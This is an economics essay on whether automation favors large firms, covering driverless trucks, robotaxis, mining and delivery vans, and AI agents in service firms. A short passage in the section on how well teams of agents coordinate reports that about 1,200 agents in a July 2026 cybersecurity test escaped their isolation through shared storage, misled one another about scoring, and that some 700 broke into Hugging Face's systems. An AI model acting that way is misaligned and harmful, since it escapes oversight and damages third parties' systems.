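The number *β* sets how much spare capacity to keep. If *β* is 1, a load of 4 needs 6 people and a load of 100 needs 110. Twenty-five suppliers with a load of 4 each would need 150 people in total, 40 more than a single supplier handling all the requests. The single supplier needs less spare capacity because some customers are busy when others are quiet. Waits are also shorter. If requests take five minutes each, a vehicle that has to wait will wait two and a half minutes on average with 6 people, and 30 seconds with 110.

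We can use Waymo's figures to estimate how much this is worth to a trucking company. A staff of 70 fits a load of about 62. Waymo's cars drove about 4 million miles a week, roughly what 1,040 trucks would cover at 200,000 miles a year. Each truck would therefore add about 0.06 to the load. Suppose each person on duty costs $30 an hour around the clock, and development costs $1 billion a year, as in the earlier example.

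| Trucks using the system | Assistants on duty | Assistance, per mile | Development, per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 | 17.5¢ | $167 |
| 1,000 | 68 | 8.9¢ | $5.00 |
| 10,000 | 625 | 8.2¢ | 50¢ |
| 100,000 | 6,078 | 8.0¢ | 5¢ |

A small carrier would pay about twice as much per mile to staff its own control room as it would through a supplier with 1,000 trucks. Beyond that size, sharing a control room among more trucks saves less than a cent a mile. Development cost per mile keeps falling, by 45 cents between 10,000 and 100,000 trucks, so it is a much stronger reason to expect few suppliers. The staffing figures are probably too high for trucks, which should need help less often on highways than taxis do in cities.

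Good data on how often vehicles need help are scarce. Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox all refused to disclose it, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). California's regulator collects some figures from Waymo, and *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 stops that needed remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026. If each took five minutes, they would keep only about six people busy around the clock, so Waymo's assistants probably spend most of their time on requests that don't involve a stop, or waiting for busy periods. The rate was 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters, even as the service grew.

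That rate also makes an earlier estimate look optimistic. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) cites a calculation that about 19,000 remote operators could support all driving in the United States if each vehicle needed help once every 397 hours. At 20 miles an hour, a stop every 200 miles or so is one every 10 hours, about 40 times as often. The two measures differ, though, because the older one counts the times a test car handed control back to a person.

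### When many vehicles need help at once

The staffing rule assumes that vehicles request help independently of one another. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told the regulator that at about 5 p.m. requests began to far exceed the usual number and answers slowed. Some cars waited at intersections, adding to the congestion, and Waymo suspended service within an hour. Between noon and 11 p.m., its cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help.

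Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, calculated how many assistants a supplier needs when requests come in batches. In their model, a car sends pictures of several situations it might soon face, and many assistants answer at once. The number of staff grows more slowly than the number of batches. Los Angeles has 2.1 times as much driving as Minneapolis but would need only 1.8 times as many assistants. But if each batch doubles in size, the staff must double too. By their approximation, a load of 100 that arrives in batches of 20 needs about 132 people, compared with 110 if the requests arrive one at a time.

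A blackout is like several hundred requests for help arriving at once. A supplier with vehicles in many cities can cope better because a power cut rarely affects two cities together, so the spread of its customers matters as well as their number. Aurora would gain less from pooling operators for its trucks between Fort Worth and Phoenix, since one dust storm could stop many of the trucks at the same time. No supplier could plausibly employ enough operators to handle every vehicle at once. Goodall estimates that about 147,000 vehicles are on Boston's roads at an average moment, nearly eight times the number of operators he estimates for the whole country.

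Software can prevent some of these surges. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out so that its cars ask for less help there. Waymo had to write that change only once, and a rival with 100 cars would have to do the same work.

### How few suppliers there are

The shares of the leading suppliers are far higher than those of the largest trucking companies or port operators.

| Market | Leading suppliers | Combined share | HHI |
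|---|---|---|---|
| Large driverless haul trucks outside China | Komatsu, Caterpillar | up to 96% | up to 4,700 |
| Driverless mining trucks in China | EACON, CiDi | about 83% | about 3,700 |
| Driverless delivery vans in China | Zelos, Neolix | 89% | 4,100 to 4,300 |
| Paid driverless rides in California | Waymo | 100% | 10,000 |

The first three rows count vehicles and the last counts rides. The first row assumes that the 78 converted trucks at the Roy Hill iron ore mine are the only ones using another supplier's system. There are a few others, so the true figures are a little lower. In 2022 Moore described this market as "more or less 100%" Caterpillar and Komatsu. The second row assumes that every truck CiDi has shipped is still working.

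Estimates of Zelos's share of the autonomous delivery van market conflict. China Daily's *Autonomous vehicles working in public service sector set to surge* (2026) cites a transport association's count of 47,000 vans in the first quarter of 2026, with 25,000 from Zelos (53.2%) and 17,000 from Neolix (36.2%). Bai's *China Post orders record 7,000 driverless vans, Zelostech takes lead* gives Zelos more than 70%. Neolix reports more than 16,000 vans worldwide, which is close to the association's figure. With that many Neolix vans on the market, a 70% share would require Zelos to have at least 37,000, far more than the association's 25,000. Bai also credits Zelos with just over 10,000 vans, so the 70% share probably dates from when the market was much smaller, and it may also use a narrower definition of the market. The association's figures are the better guide for 2026.

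The Chinese state-owned company ZPMC makes most of the world's quay cranes, usually estimated at about 70%. That share overstates its control over port automation, because most of the terminals in Knatz and colleagues' survey connected the equipment and software themselves.

Warehouse robots have had many more suppliers, including the start-ups that replaced Kiva. One likely reason is that a slow robot on a private floor doesn't need millions of miles of road testing.

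Buyers can be numerous and small even when there are only two main suppliers. If each operator had 12 vans, like the ZTO parcel outlet described earlier, 47,000 vans would be enough for nearly 4,000 operators. Groceries, pharmacies and other customers outside parcel delivery account for more than half of Neolix's sales, and Neolix has also offered its vans as a service since 2025. Some buyers are very large, such as China Post, whose order for 7,000 vans over four years attracted more than 100 bidders, of which it shortlisted ten. Many firms apparently want to supply vans, though some bidders may have planned to use another company's driving system.

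### Robotaxis: supplier and operator in one firm

Waymo develops the driving system, runs most of its cars itself and sells rides through its own app. It therefore bears the costs of both development and the fleet, and a taxi firm can't subscribe to its system the way a carrier can subscribe to Aurora's.

Few companies have got as far as selling driverless rides in California. By my count of the California Public Utilities Commission's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, 13 companies have filed reports in the commission's pilot program since late 2018, and eight of them no longer do. Only Waymo and Cruise, which General Motors owned, have reported under the permits for paid service, and Cruise's last report covered the summer of 2024. Nuro, Tensor, WeRide and Zoox remain in the pilot program, which doesn't allow fares, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides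 Belong to Waymo* (2026). Tesla's rides in California have an employee in the driver's seat and run under the same kind of permit that a limousine company holds.

In September 2026 Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California, 50% more than a year earlier. In October it had about 4,000 to 4,500 cars in 15 metropolitan areas nationwide and planned to expand the fleet fivefold, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026).

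Even a company that provided every driverless ride would have only a small share of all taxi rides. Platform Aeronaut estimates that robotaxis provide barely 1% as many rides as Uber and Lyft do in the United States, and that Waymo's price premium over Uber has shrunk from 30–40% in mid-2025 to about 13%. As long as human drivers compete for the same passengers, Waymo can't charge much more than they do. Its costs are also a problem, because 47.9% of its California miles in the third quarter had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the second.

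### Who might own the robotaxis

Moove, Avis, Transdev and Lyft's subsidiary Flexdrive run depots for Waymo in various cities, which moves some of the cost of buildings and staff to them. A local firm could do this work without developing any software, though most of these partners are large. But Waymo is taking more control of passenger bookings. Riders in Austin and Atlanta book its cars through Uber, though Waymo ended a similar partnership in Phoenix in 2026 and plans to end Uber's exclusive rights in the other two cities in January 2028. It is making this change even though its cars reportedly get 25 to 30 trips a day on Uber's app, compared with an average of about 19 across its whole fleet.

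Uber plans to buy or finance cars that use many suppliers' driving systems. Its largest commitment was for at least 20,000 Lucid cars with Nuro's system, since raised to 35,000. Uber or its fleet partners will own these cars. It also has agreements with Volkswagen, Wayve, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility, among others. Uber argues that demand for rides changes too quickly for a fleet of robotaxis alone, and that human drivers can cover the peaks. Waymo's empty miles give that argument some support. But in August 2026 Uber had fewer than 200 robotaxis from other suppliers taking paid rides in the United States. If its plan succeeds, there will be more suppliers of driving systems, but one very large company will own many of the cars.

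Tesla has long said that owners will be able to add their own cars to its ride service. If a million owners each added one car, the HHI for car ownership would be close to zero, but a single company would still supply the driving system. Tesla is a long way from that. In August, estimates of its active robotaxi fleet ranged from about 20 to about 100 cars, and the company was concentrating on the Cybercab, a purpose-built two-seater. Elon Musk has also said that Tesla must collect driving data specific to the Cybercab before expanding, so the data from millions of customers' cars may be a smaller advantage than many investors assumed.

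### Lock-in and the haulage standard

Once a mine installs one supplier's haulage system, switching to another can be very expensive. In 2022 Moore reported that Caterpillar's system worked only with Caterpillar's dispatch software, MineStar, and that Komatsu's required software from Modular, a company Komatsu owns. The mine also had to fit positioning equipment to every other vehicle in the pit, which at a big mine might include more than 200 pickups and other light vehicles. Its maps, production records and staff training depended on the supplier's software.

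If switching would cost the mine $20 million in new equipment, training and lost output, the current supplier could charge up to $2 million a year more than a rival over the next ten years, ignoring interest, without giving the mine a reason to leave. A trucking company is less exposed, because trucks from two suppliers can share a highway without a common control system. It could buy its next 50 trucks from another supplier, though an owner with a single truck can't split its fleet between suppliers.

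The mining industry has tried to reduce lock-in with a common standard. ISO's *Autonomous system and fleet management system interoperability* (2024), known as ISO 23725, defines how dispatch software exchanges messages, maps, truck data and task assignments with an autonomous haulage system, which drives the trucks. If both suppliers follow it, a mine could replace either system without replacing the other. Wenco's *ISO 23725:2024 Published Standard* (2024) says that Wenco has championed the standard since 2018. Wenco sells dispatch software and belongs to the truck maker Hitachi, so it stands to gain customers from Caterpillar and Komatsu.

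According to ISO, the standard leaves the two suppliers to agree between themselves on the information needed to carry out tasks safely. A dominant supplier could follow the standard and still be slow to reach agreement with a rival. The standard also doesn't seem to cover two driving systems sharing the same pit, so a mine that wanted to replace its trucks a few at a time would still need the two suppliers to cooperate.

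### Retrofits, new suppliers and carmakers

Retrofit kits lower the cost of switching, but the new companies that supply them have taken longer to establish themselves than they hoped. In 2022 Wenco's chief executive, Andrew Pyne, told Moore that all the new companies were still a couple of years from running a large fleet, because automating one truck is much easier than coordinating many.

The biggest entry into the market came from Chinese suppliers, which began with smaller trucks that Caterpillar and Komatsu had largely neglected. Caterpillar and Komatsu now account for only about 23% of driverless mining trucks, counting trucks of all sizes equally. Chinese suppliers are also starting to win work abroad, as EACON has done at Havana Pit in Australia. Caterpillar and Komatsu's lead in very large trucks did not protect them in the rest of the market, and it may not last.

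Carmakers are entering the market for autonomous delivery vans, but they often rely on existing suppliers for the driving systems. Dongfeng launched four vans with technology it developed with Zelos and took more than 4,000 orders, and GAC is working with Neolix. These carmakers contribute factories and repair networks. Changan, which works with the retailer JD's logistics arm, has 820 service stations where a small operator could get a van repaired. Buyers will have more makes of van to choose from, and Zelos and Neolix can spread their development costs over the carmakers' sales as well as their own.

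## How AI agents change the cost structure of a service firm

A service firm that uses AI agents buys no machines, whereas even a small operator of driverless vans has to pay for its vans. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps with little human direction, such as settling an insurance claim or preparing a set of accounts. It runs in a data center, and the firm pays for computing as it uses it. This removes several of the costs that gave large operators an advantage in trucking, mining and ports, though some fixed costs remain.

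### What the user of an agent pays for

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, point out that training the large AI models behind agents has a high fixed cost, while the cost of running agents is mostly proportional to use. Some suppliers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, train their own models. Others, such as Harvey and Sierra, adapt other companies' models to particular kinds of work. A service firm that buys agents from either kind of supplier pays for the training only through the price, much as a carrier with a subscription pays for the driving system by the mile.

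Unlike a parked truck, an idle agent costs its user almost nothing. A tax adviser could run 200 agents in the week before the filing deadline and none in August, and pay about the same per tax return as a much larger firm. The data center operator is responsible for keeping the computers busy.

| Cost | Driverless truck | AI agent | Would a better model lower the agent's cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
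| Equipment | about $270,000 for tractor and sensors | none | nothing to lower |
| Each job | driving fee, fuel, wear | computing | perhaps, but hard jobs may use more of it |
| Fitting it into the business | yards, trailers, retrained dispatchers | links to the firm's software | probably by a lot |
| Data | supplier maps the routes | firm puts its own records in order | partly |
| Supervision | mostly the supplier's remote assistants | mostly the firm's own staff | yes, but it still grows with the work |
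| Liability | carrier, perhaps shared with supplier | unsettled | only by reducing errors |
| Regulatory approval | mostly the supplier | depends on the profession | hardly |

### Which of these costs fall as models improve

The cost most likely to fall is integration, which involves connecting the agent to the firm's records, deciding what the agent may do, and rewriting procedures that assumed a person would do the job. Much of this is programming, which AI models now do well. The cost may not fall equally for all firms, though. According to *The Headless Firm* (2026), rewriting internal systems gets disproportionately expensive as firms grow, because large firms have more old systems that depend on one another. If so, a large firm can't simply spread its integration cost over more work, the way a carrier can spread the cost of a control room.

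Data could give large firms a longer-lasting advantage. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which agents produce training data as they work and the firm uses the data to improve all its agents. A firm with more cases would then have better agents. But if the agents' supplier collects data from all its customers, as the supplier of a driving system can, small firms also benefit from large firms' data.

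The cost of checking an agent's work behaves more like a wage, because it grows with the amount of work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a task as many small decisions, some of which are new to the agent and need human judgment. People have to specify, check and correct the work, and the effort for each grows with the size of the task. If 10% of decisions are new, a job with 1,000 decisions needs human judgment on 100 of them, and a job twice as large needs it on 200. A better agent might cut the share to 2%, which reduces those numbers to 20 and 40, but the effort still doubles when the job doubles in size. In this model, human effort stops growing with the size of the job only when nothing is new to the agent.

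Checking AI agents' work gives large firms little advantage. Most office work can wait a few hours to be checked, unlike a driverless taxi's request for help, so even a small firm can keep its checkers busy.

Liability and approval depend more on the law than on the model. Hadfield and Koh discuss the option of registering each agent to a person or company that answers for everything it does. They note that the law seldom holds people responsible for what they could not foresee or control, and an agent with very general instructions may do many such things. Shahidi and colleagues report that a 2024 EU directive extends product liability to software and its updates, which should shift some of the risk to developers. Hadfield and Koh also suggest that agents may need something like an occupational license to work in law or finance. A supplier could get such a license once for all its customers,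 but if every firm needs approval for its own setup, the cost falls hardest on small firms.

The break-even formula from trucking also works here, with claims in place of miles. Suppose an insurance office pays staff $20 a claim, and each person handles 2,500 a year.

| | Today's model | Better model | Better model, costly approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, per claim | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| Checking, per claim | $6 | $2 | $2 |
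| Saving, per claim | $12 | $16 | $16 |
| Integration and data, per year | $80,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Approval and legal cover, per year | $40,000 | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| Claims needed to break even | 10,000 | 4,000 | 14,000 |
| Staff who now handle that many | 4 | 1.6 | 5.6 |

In this invented example, a better model makes agents worthwhile for an office of two people, and a stricter regulator raises the minimum office size to six. An office would need 500 people to justify using agents only if approval cost about $20 million a year. As in trucking, ordinary fixed costs would mainly hurt one-person firms.

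### Competence, coordination and the best size of a firm

Size could also matter because it affects how well workers cooperate. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why one giant firm doesn't employ everybody. Part of the usual answer is that people in large organizations spend more time in meetings, lose information when they hand work over, and pursue their own goals. AI agents may not have the same limits.

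*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, models a firm whose workers can be human or AI. Unlike the model of factory robots discussed earlier, it has no fixed costs. Each worker has some skill at each task and a separate ability to coordinate. A firm's competence, *L*, depends on its workers' average skill at each task, with a heavy penalty for tasks where that average is low. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of 1.8 working alone. An equal mix of such coders and writers with the opposite scores has a competence of 5.

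In their worked example, a firm with *m* workers and average coordination *y* produces this much per worker:

$$\frac{F}{m} = L \times e^{1.75\,m/(1+m)} \times (1+m)^{y} \times \frac{1}{1+m}$$

The exponential term is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. The next term is the gain from building on colleagues' output. The last is the loss from splitting attention among more people. Output per worker peaks where one more worker's gain from dividing the work, 1.75/(1 + *m*)², equals the net loss from coordinating, (1 − *y*)/(1 + *m*). That gives the best size:

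$$m^* = \frac{1.75}{1-y} - 1$$

The best firm size doesn't depend on competence, because doubling competence doubles output per worker in a firm of any size. With coordination of 0.75, the best size is 1.75/0.25 − 1 = 6 workers, so twelve workers produce more as two firms of six than as one firm of twelve. Raising coordination to 0.95 raises the best size to 1.75/0.05 − 1 = 34 workers.

| Average coordination | Best size | Output per worker at that size | Output per worker in a firm of six |
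|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 8.2 | 7.3 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 9.7 | 7.9 |

The output columns use a competence of 1.8. As coordination approaches 1, the best size grows very quickly, while the penalty for being small grows more slowly. At a coordination of 0.99, a firm of six produces about 19% less per worker than a firm of 174. That gap might put the smaller firm out of business in a competitive market, but it could perhaps survive if it knew its local customers well.

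### What happens when coordination passes 1

If coordination is above 1, the gain from building on colleagues' work always exceeds the loss from split attention, so output per worker keeps rising with firm size and there is no best size. At 1.1, a firm with 10,000 agents produces about 26% more per agent than a firm with 1,000, and one with 100,000 produces another 26% more. Splitting production between two firms therefore costs more than keeping it in one.

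Imas and colleagues prove how this affects a market as demand grows without limit. If AI coordination is below 1, the industry grows by adding firms, and each firm's share shrinks towards zero. If it is above 1, their version of the HHI, a measure of market concentration, rises to its maximum. Real markets are finite, so a more modest version of this outcome would be a few large firms that rely mostly on AI. In their example, a niche market with demand for at most 200 units still supports firms staffed by people, because it is too small for the giant firm's advantage to matter.

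The change could be sudden. An improvement from 0.5 to 0.75 raises the best size from 2.5 to 6, while an improvement from 0.999 to 1.001 removes the limit. Beyond the threshold, the giant firm's workforce may shrink again, because fewer agents can meet demand. Its share of sales would stay high, so counting workers or agents would measure concentration poorly.

### Why firms may shrink first

AI agents may well get better at their tasks before they get better at working together. A firm that replaces people with agents that coordinate poorly lowers its average coordination, and therefore its best size. Suppose the staff of a consultancy have a coordination of 0.9, which gives a best size of about 16. If the firm fills half its positions with agents whose coordination is 0.6, the average drops to 0.75 and the best size to six, of which three are people. Its payroll falls from about 16 people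 to three, even if every agent is excellent at its job.

People who coordinate well become more valuable in this period. In the model's example, two coordinators who are weak at both coding and writing raise the best firm size from six to seven and earn much more than they could working alone. Once agents coordinate better than they do, these coordinators are among the first to lose their jobs.

### How much weight the model can bear

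The formula is an assumption, which Imas and colleagues call "a little 'ad hoc'", and the figure of 1.75 is not based on data. A single number represents everything that makes cooperation work, including shared norms and honest reporting. The model also assumes that any firm can rent unlimited identical copies of the AI at a constant price, which leaves out computing shortages and discounts for big customers. Small firms in the model therefore have the same access to AI as large ones, and size matters only through its effect on coordination.

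The assumption about competition is also strong. In the model, every firm breaks even, and an outsider can offer to replace the whole industry if that would leave nobody worse off. So even a firm that holds the entire market can't overcharge its customers. A real monopolist might face no such rival, because an entrant would need to be just as large from its first day.

The paper presents its results as scenarios rather than forecasts. It lists regulation, competition among AI suppliers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts as factors that would probably stop one firm from taking over. Its distinction between competence and coordination is useful and doesn't depend on the exact formula. A model can get much better at individual tasks without giving large firms any new advantage.

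### How well teams of agents coordinate

Current agents are well below the threshold, according to the evidence that Imas and colleagues cite. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) reports failure rates of 41% to 87% across benchmark tasks, from causes such as lost information and poor checking. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) reports that adding agents lowered performance by 39% to 70% on planning tasks where each step depends on the one before, and that uncoordinated groups multiplied errors by up to 17 times.

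Ord's *Swarm Scaling* (2026) estimates that a team's output grows as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so ten times as many agents produce only three to five times as much. Using these values for coordination in the formula gives a best size of two to five agents, though that result relies on the invented 1.75. The estimate also ignores speed. A client who needs an answer by tomorrow may pay for ten agents to do what one could do in a week.

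*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) measured groups of agents that debate their answers to hard test questions. Total output grew with group size raised to the power of 0.01 on one test and 0.13 on the other, so ten agents produced only about 1.02 and 1.35 times as much as one. Human groups in older studies of teamwork did far better. But debating one question is a poor comparison for the work of a firm, because the agents aren't dividing up the work. Copies of the same model probably also make many of the same mistakes, so asking ten of them helps less than asking ten different people.

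By autumn 2026, thousands of agents were working in parallel on open mathematical problems. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said in September that coordination among agents accounted for less than 10% of recent breakthroughs, and that most came from single agents working for longer. He also described a problem in training, where agents tend to settle into working separately instead of dividing up the task.

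During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared storage area and exchanged 70,000 messages through it. They convinced one another of false ideas about how the test would score them, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. So agents can organize in large numbers without being told to, but a firm needs them to do so on the job it gave them, which is harder. The findings of these studies also go out of date quickly, and agents that a company has trained to cooperate could do much better than the teams studied.

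### Buying a service instead of employing people

Firms could also shrink because agents make it easier to buy from outsiders. Coase argued that firms exist partly because using the market is costly. A company has to find a supplier, agree on a price, write a contract and check the work. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to do these things very cheaply, which would change what a firm makes itself and what it buys.

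Suppose an architect's office employs a bookkeeper for $60,000 a year. A specialist firm would do the work for $45,000, but finding, negotiating with and checking the specialist costs another $20,000, so the office keeps its bookkeeper. If agents cut those extra costs to $5,000, outsourcing becomes $10,000 cheaper than employing the bookkeeper. The office then shrinks by one person, and the specialist firm may grow. If every office in the city makes the same choice and uses the same specialist, bookkeeping becomes more concentrated and architecture becomes less concentrated.

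The argument also depends on in-house costs staying the same. If agents cut the cost of the bookkeeper's work to $40,000, the office would do better to keep it in-house. Shahidi and colleagues predict large shifts in what firms make and buy, but they don't say that firms will get smaller, and their September 2025 draft doesn't cover the effect on production costs. Hadfield and Koh see a strong case that firms will get larger. Agents exchange information almost instantly and developers can try to train them not to shirk, so the costs that limit large organizations could fall as well. They cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which cheaper coordination suddenly turns an economy of specialists into one with a few large firms active in many industries.

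Which cost falls further may depend on the industry. *The Headless Firm* predicts that AI will favor large firms in fields where knowledge goes out of date slowly, because they can build their own AI systems and use them for years. Where knowledge changes quickly, an in-house system soon falls behind what suppliers sell, and a small firm that buys the latest tools has the advantage. On this reasoning, payroll processing would favor large firms more than cybersecurity advice would.

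### Can the threat of automation keep new firms out?

These arguments are about costs, whereas *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) looks at demand, because workers are also customers. In its model, a firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving, *s*. The worker who loses the job spends less, which costs the industry ℓ in sales. That loss is spread across all *N* firms, so the firm that automated bears only ℓ/*N*. It automates if *s* is greater than ℓ/*N*, so firms in a crowded industry automate even when they would all be better off if none did.

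This can deter entrants. Suppose automating a task saves a firm $2 but costs the industry $9 in sales, split evenly among the firms. With four firms, each bears $2.25 of the loss, more than it would save, so none automates. With five, each bears only $1.80, so all of them automate, and each saves $2 a task but loses $9 in sales. Suppose also that the firms share $120 million a year of outside demand and each has a million tasks. Four firms earn $30 million each. Five would earn $24 million each without automation, but because all five would automate, they would earn only $17 million. If entering costs the equivalent of $22 million a year, the fifth firm stays out, and the other four keep their profits without replacing any workers.

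The result holds only if the entry cost falls in a middle range, between $17 million and $30 million in this example, and every task is equally easy to automate. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let each further task cost more to integrate, firms automate a little more with each entrant instead of all at once, and the deterrent disappears. That version is closer to how service firms behave, since they usually automate their easiest tasks first.

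The deterrent also works only if automation reduces the industry's sales by more than it saves in wages. The $9 in the example is correct only if workers spend all of their income on their own industry's product. Accountants spend very little of their income on accountancy. If they spent 1% of it there, and an agent halved the cost of a task, the saving would be at least 50 times the lost sales, and even a firm with no competitors would automate. The model is therefore more useful for studying layoffs across a whole economy than the number of firms in one service industry.

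## What service industries show so far about firm size

Statistical offices ask firms whether they use AI at all, and in every country with recent figures, large firms are more likely to report using it. The gap varies a great deal, and some of the gap comes from the way the question works. The offices don't measure how well AI agents work together inside a firm, which largely determines the best firm size in the coordination model.

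### Use of AI by size of firm

The US Census Bureau sends its business survey to 200,000 firms every two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six rounds up to early October 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 40.7% had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 23.3% of firms with one to four. Firms with five to nine employees had the lowest rate, at 21.1%, so use didn't rise steadily with size.

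The ONS, Britain's statistical office, also counts very small firms, as does Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026). European Union surveys usually cover only firms with ten or more employees. In the table, the German split by size comes from Retail-News' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen in Deutschland nutzt inzwischen KI* (2026), the Irish split from the CSO, Ireland's statistical office, and the average for a group of mostly rich countries from the OECD (2026).

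| Where and when | Small firms using AI | Large firms using AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, spring 2026 | 19.9% (1 to 4 employees) | 27.8% (100 or more) | 8 points |
| United States, October 2026 | 23.3% (1 to 4) | 40.7% (250 or more) | 17 points |
| Britain, June 2026 | 28% (0 to 9) | 49% (250 or more) | 21 points |
| OECD countries, 2025 | 17.4% (10 to 49) | 52.0% (250 or more) | 35 points |
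| Germany, 2026 | 33% (10 to 49) | 73% (250 or more) | 40 points |
| Ireland, 2025 | 17.2% (10 to 49) | 57.7% (250 or more) | 41 points |

Some of the gap is arithmetic. If every employee has the same chance *p* of using AI, the chance that a firm with *n* employees has at least one user is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If every employee has a 2% chance of using AI (*p* = 2%), whatever the firm's size, 6% of three-person firms would have a user, compared with 40% of firms with 25 people and 99% of firms with 250. Allen (2026) also warns in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, that a large firm more easily counts as an adopter, while the effect on its business may be smaller. No survey finds a rate near 99%, so respondents evidently don't count every colleague who opens a chatbot, or don't know about them.

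Small firms are also more likely to see no use for AI. In Canada, 41.4% of firms with one to four employees called it irrelevant to their business, compared with 21.3% of firms with 100 or more. If we exclude those firms and assume that none of them uses AI, the share of users among the remaining firms is 34% for the smaller group and 35% for the larger. Excluding them all probably goes too far, since a plumber who calls AI irrelevant may just not have found a use for it yet. But the result suggests that the kind of work a firm does explains much of the Canadian gap in AI use.

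### Is the gap widening?

Whether the gap in AI use between large and small firms is growing depends on how you measure it. ICSB's *SME AI adoption gap widens* (2026), from an international association for small business, reports that AI use among small firms in OECD countries rose from 7% in 2023 to 17.5% in 2025, while use among large firms rose from 30.4% to 52.1%. The difference grew from 23 to 35 percentage points, but the ratio of the large-firm rate to the small-firm rate fell from 4.3 to 3.0.

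Both changes are normal for a technology that large firms took up first and that is still spreading. The percentage-point gap between large and small firms has to shrink eventually, because adoption among large firms can't exceed 100%. Finland may be getting close to that stage. According to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026), 83% of firms with at least 100 employees used AI in the spring, and the share of all firms using it rose by 17 points in a year. In Germany, the share of firms with ten or more employees using AI rose from 26% to 37%, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), but use was still spreading faster among large firms than small ones.

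The gap in AI use between large and small American firms seems to have widened between December 2025 and May 2026 and hardly changed since. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that use rose over those months among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. By October, use had risen from under 20% to 23.3% among the smallest firms and from 37% to 40.7% among the largest. The October figures are averages of six surveys and the spring ones may not be, so they may not be directly comparable.

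We can't extend this comparison further back because the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services until November 2025, when it broadened the question to any business function. On October 19, 2026 it changed the wording again, from "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence", to comply with an executive order. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 10% of firms answered during the Bureau's last special survey on AI, so the results also depend on how well the Bureau's weighting corrects for the firms that didn't reply.

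### From any use to agents at work

Engels and Scheufen (2026) report in *KI in Unternehmen* that six in ten German industrial firms and related service firms use AI, up from just under four in ten in 2024, but often with free tools. A free chatbot has no fixed cost, so even a one-person firm can break even on it. Firm size should matter more once a firm pays to connect an AI agent to its own records.

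The British figures go against this expectation. Among firms that use AI, 17% of those with fewer than ten employees said they used it extensively, compared with 9% of those with 250 or more. Multiplying by the shares that use AI at all gives 4.8% of all very small firms and 4.4% of all large ones, which is nearly the same. The ONS warns that large firms were much more likely to be unsure how widely their staff used AI, and a firm with three employees may count as an extensive user just because all three use a chatbot.

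Canada has better data on virtual agents and chatbots, a use of AI that is close to an agent. Of the large firms that used AI, 50.5% used it for this purpose, or 14% of all large firms. Chatbots weren't among the two most common uses at firms with one to four employees, so at most 29.4% of AI users that size used them, or about 6% of all such firms. Large firms were therefore 1.4 times as likely to use AI for anything, but at least 2.4 times as likely to use chatbots. They also spent more on fitting AI into the business. Among AI users, 32.8% of large firms had hired people with AI skills, compared with 8.2% of the smallest.

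Surveys with direct questions about agents are less representative. In a McKinsey survey of 1,993 people in 105 countries, reported by the Montana Standard, 23% of organizations were scaling up an agent system somewhere in the business and another 39% were experimenting. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports another survey in which about two in ten organizations were scaling up coding agents, rising to 31% of larger ones. The small firms in OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026) mostly used off-the-shelf products, and only some were experimenting with agents.

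The size gap therefore seems wider for agents than for AI in general, but the evidence is poor. None of these surveys measures how much of a firm's work agents complete. The effect on staffing looks small so far. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in the American survey that ended in February 2026, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their employment and 2.0% said it had reduced it, with similar answers from small and large firms.

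### Earlier technology and the growth of large firms

The evidence on older technology is clearer and points to an advantage for large firms. Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang (2023), in *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, used American census data and found that firms that invested more heavily in information technology grew larger, with sales growing more than staff. In the model of factory robots, large firms also gained sales faster than employees.

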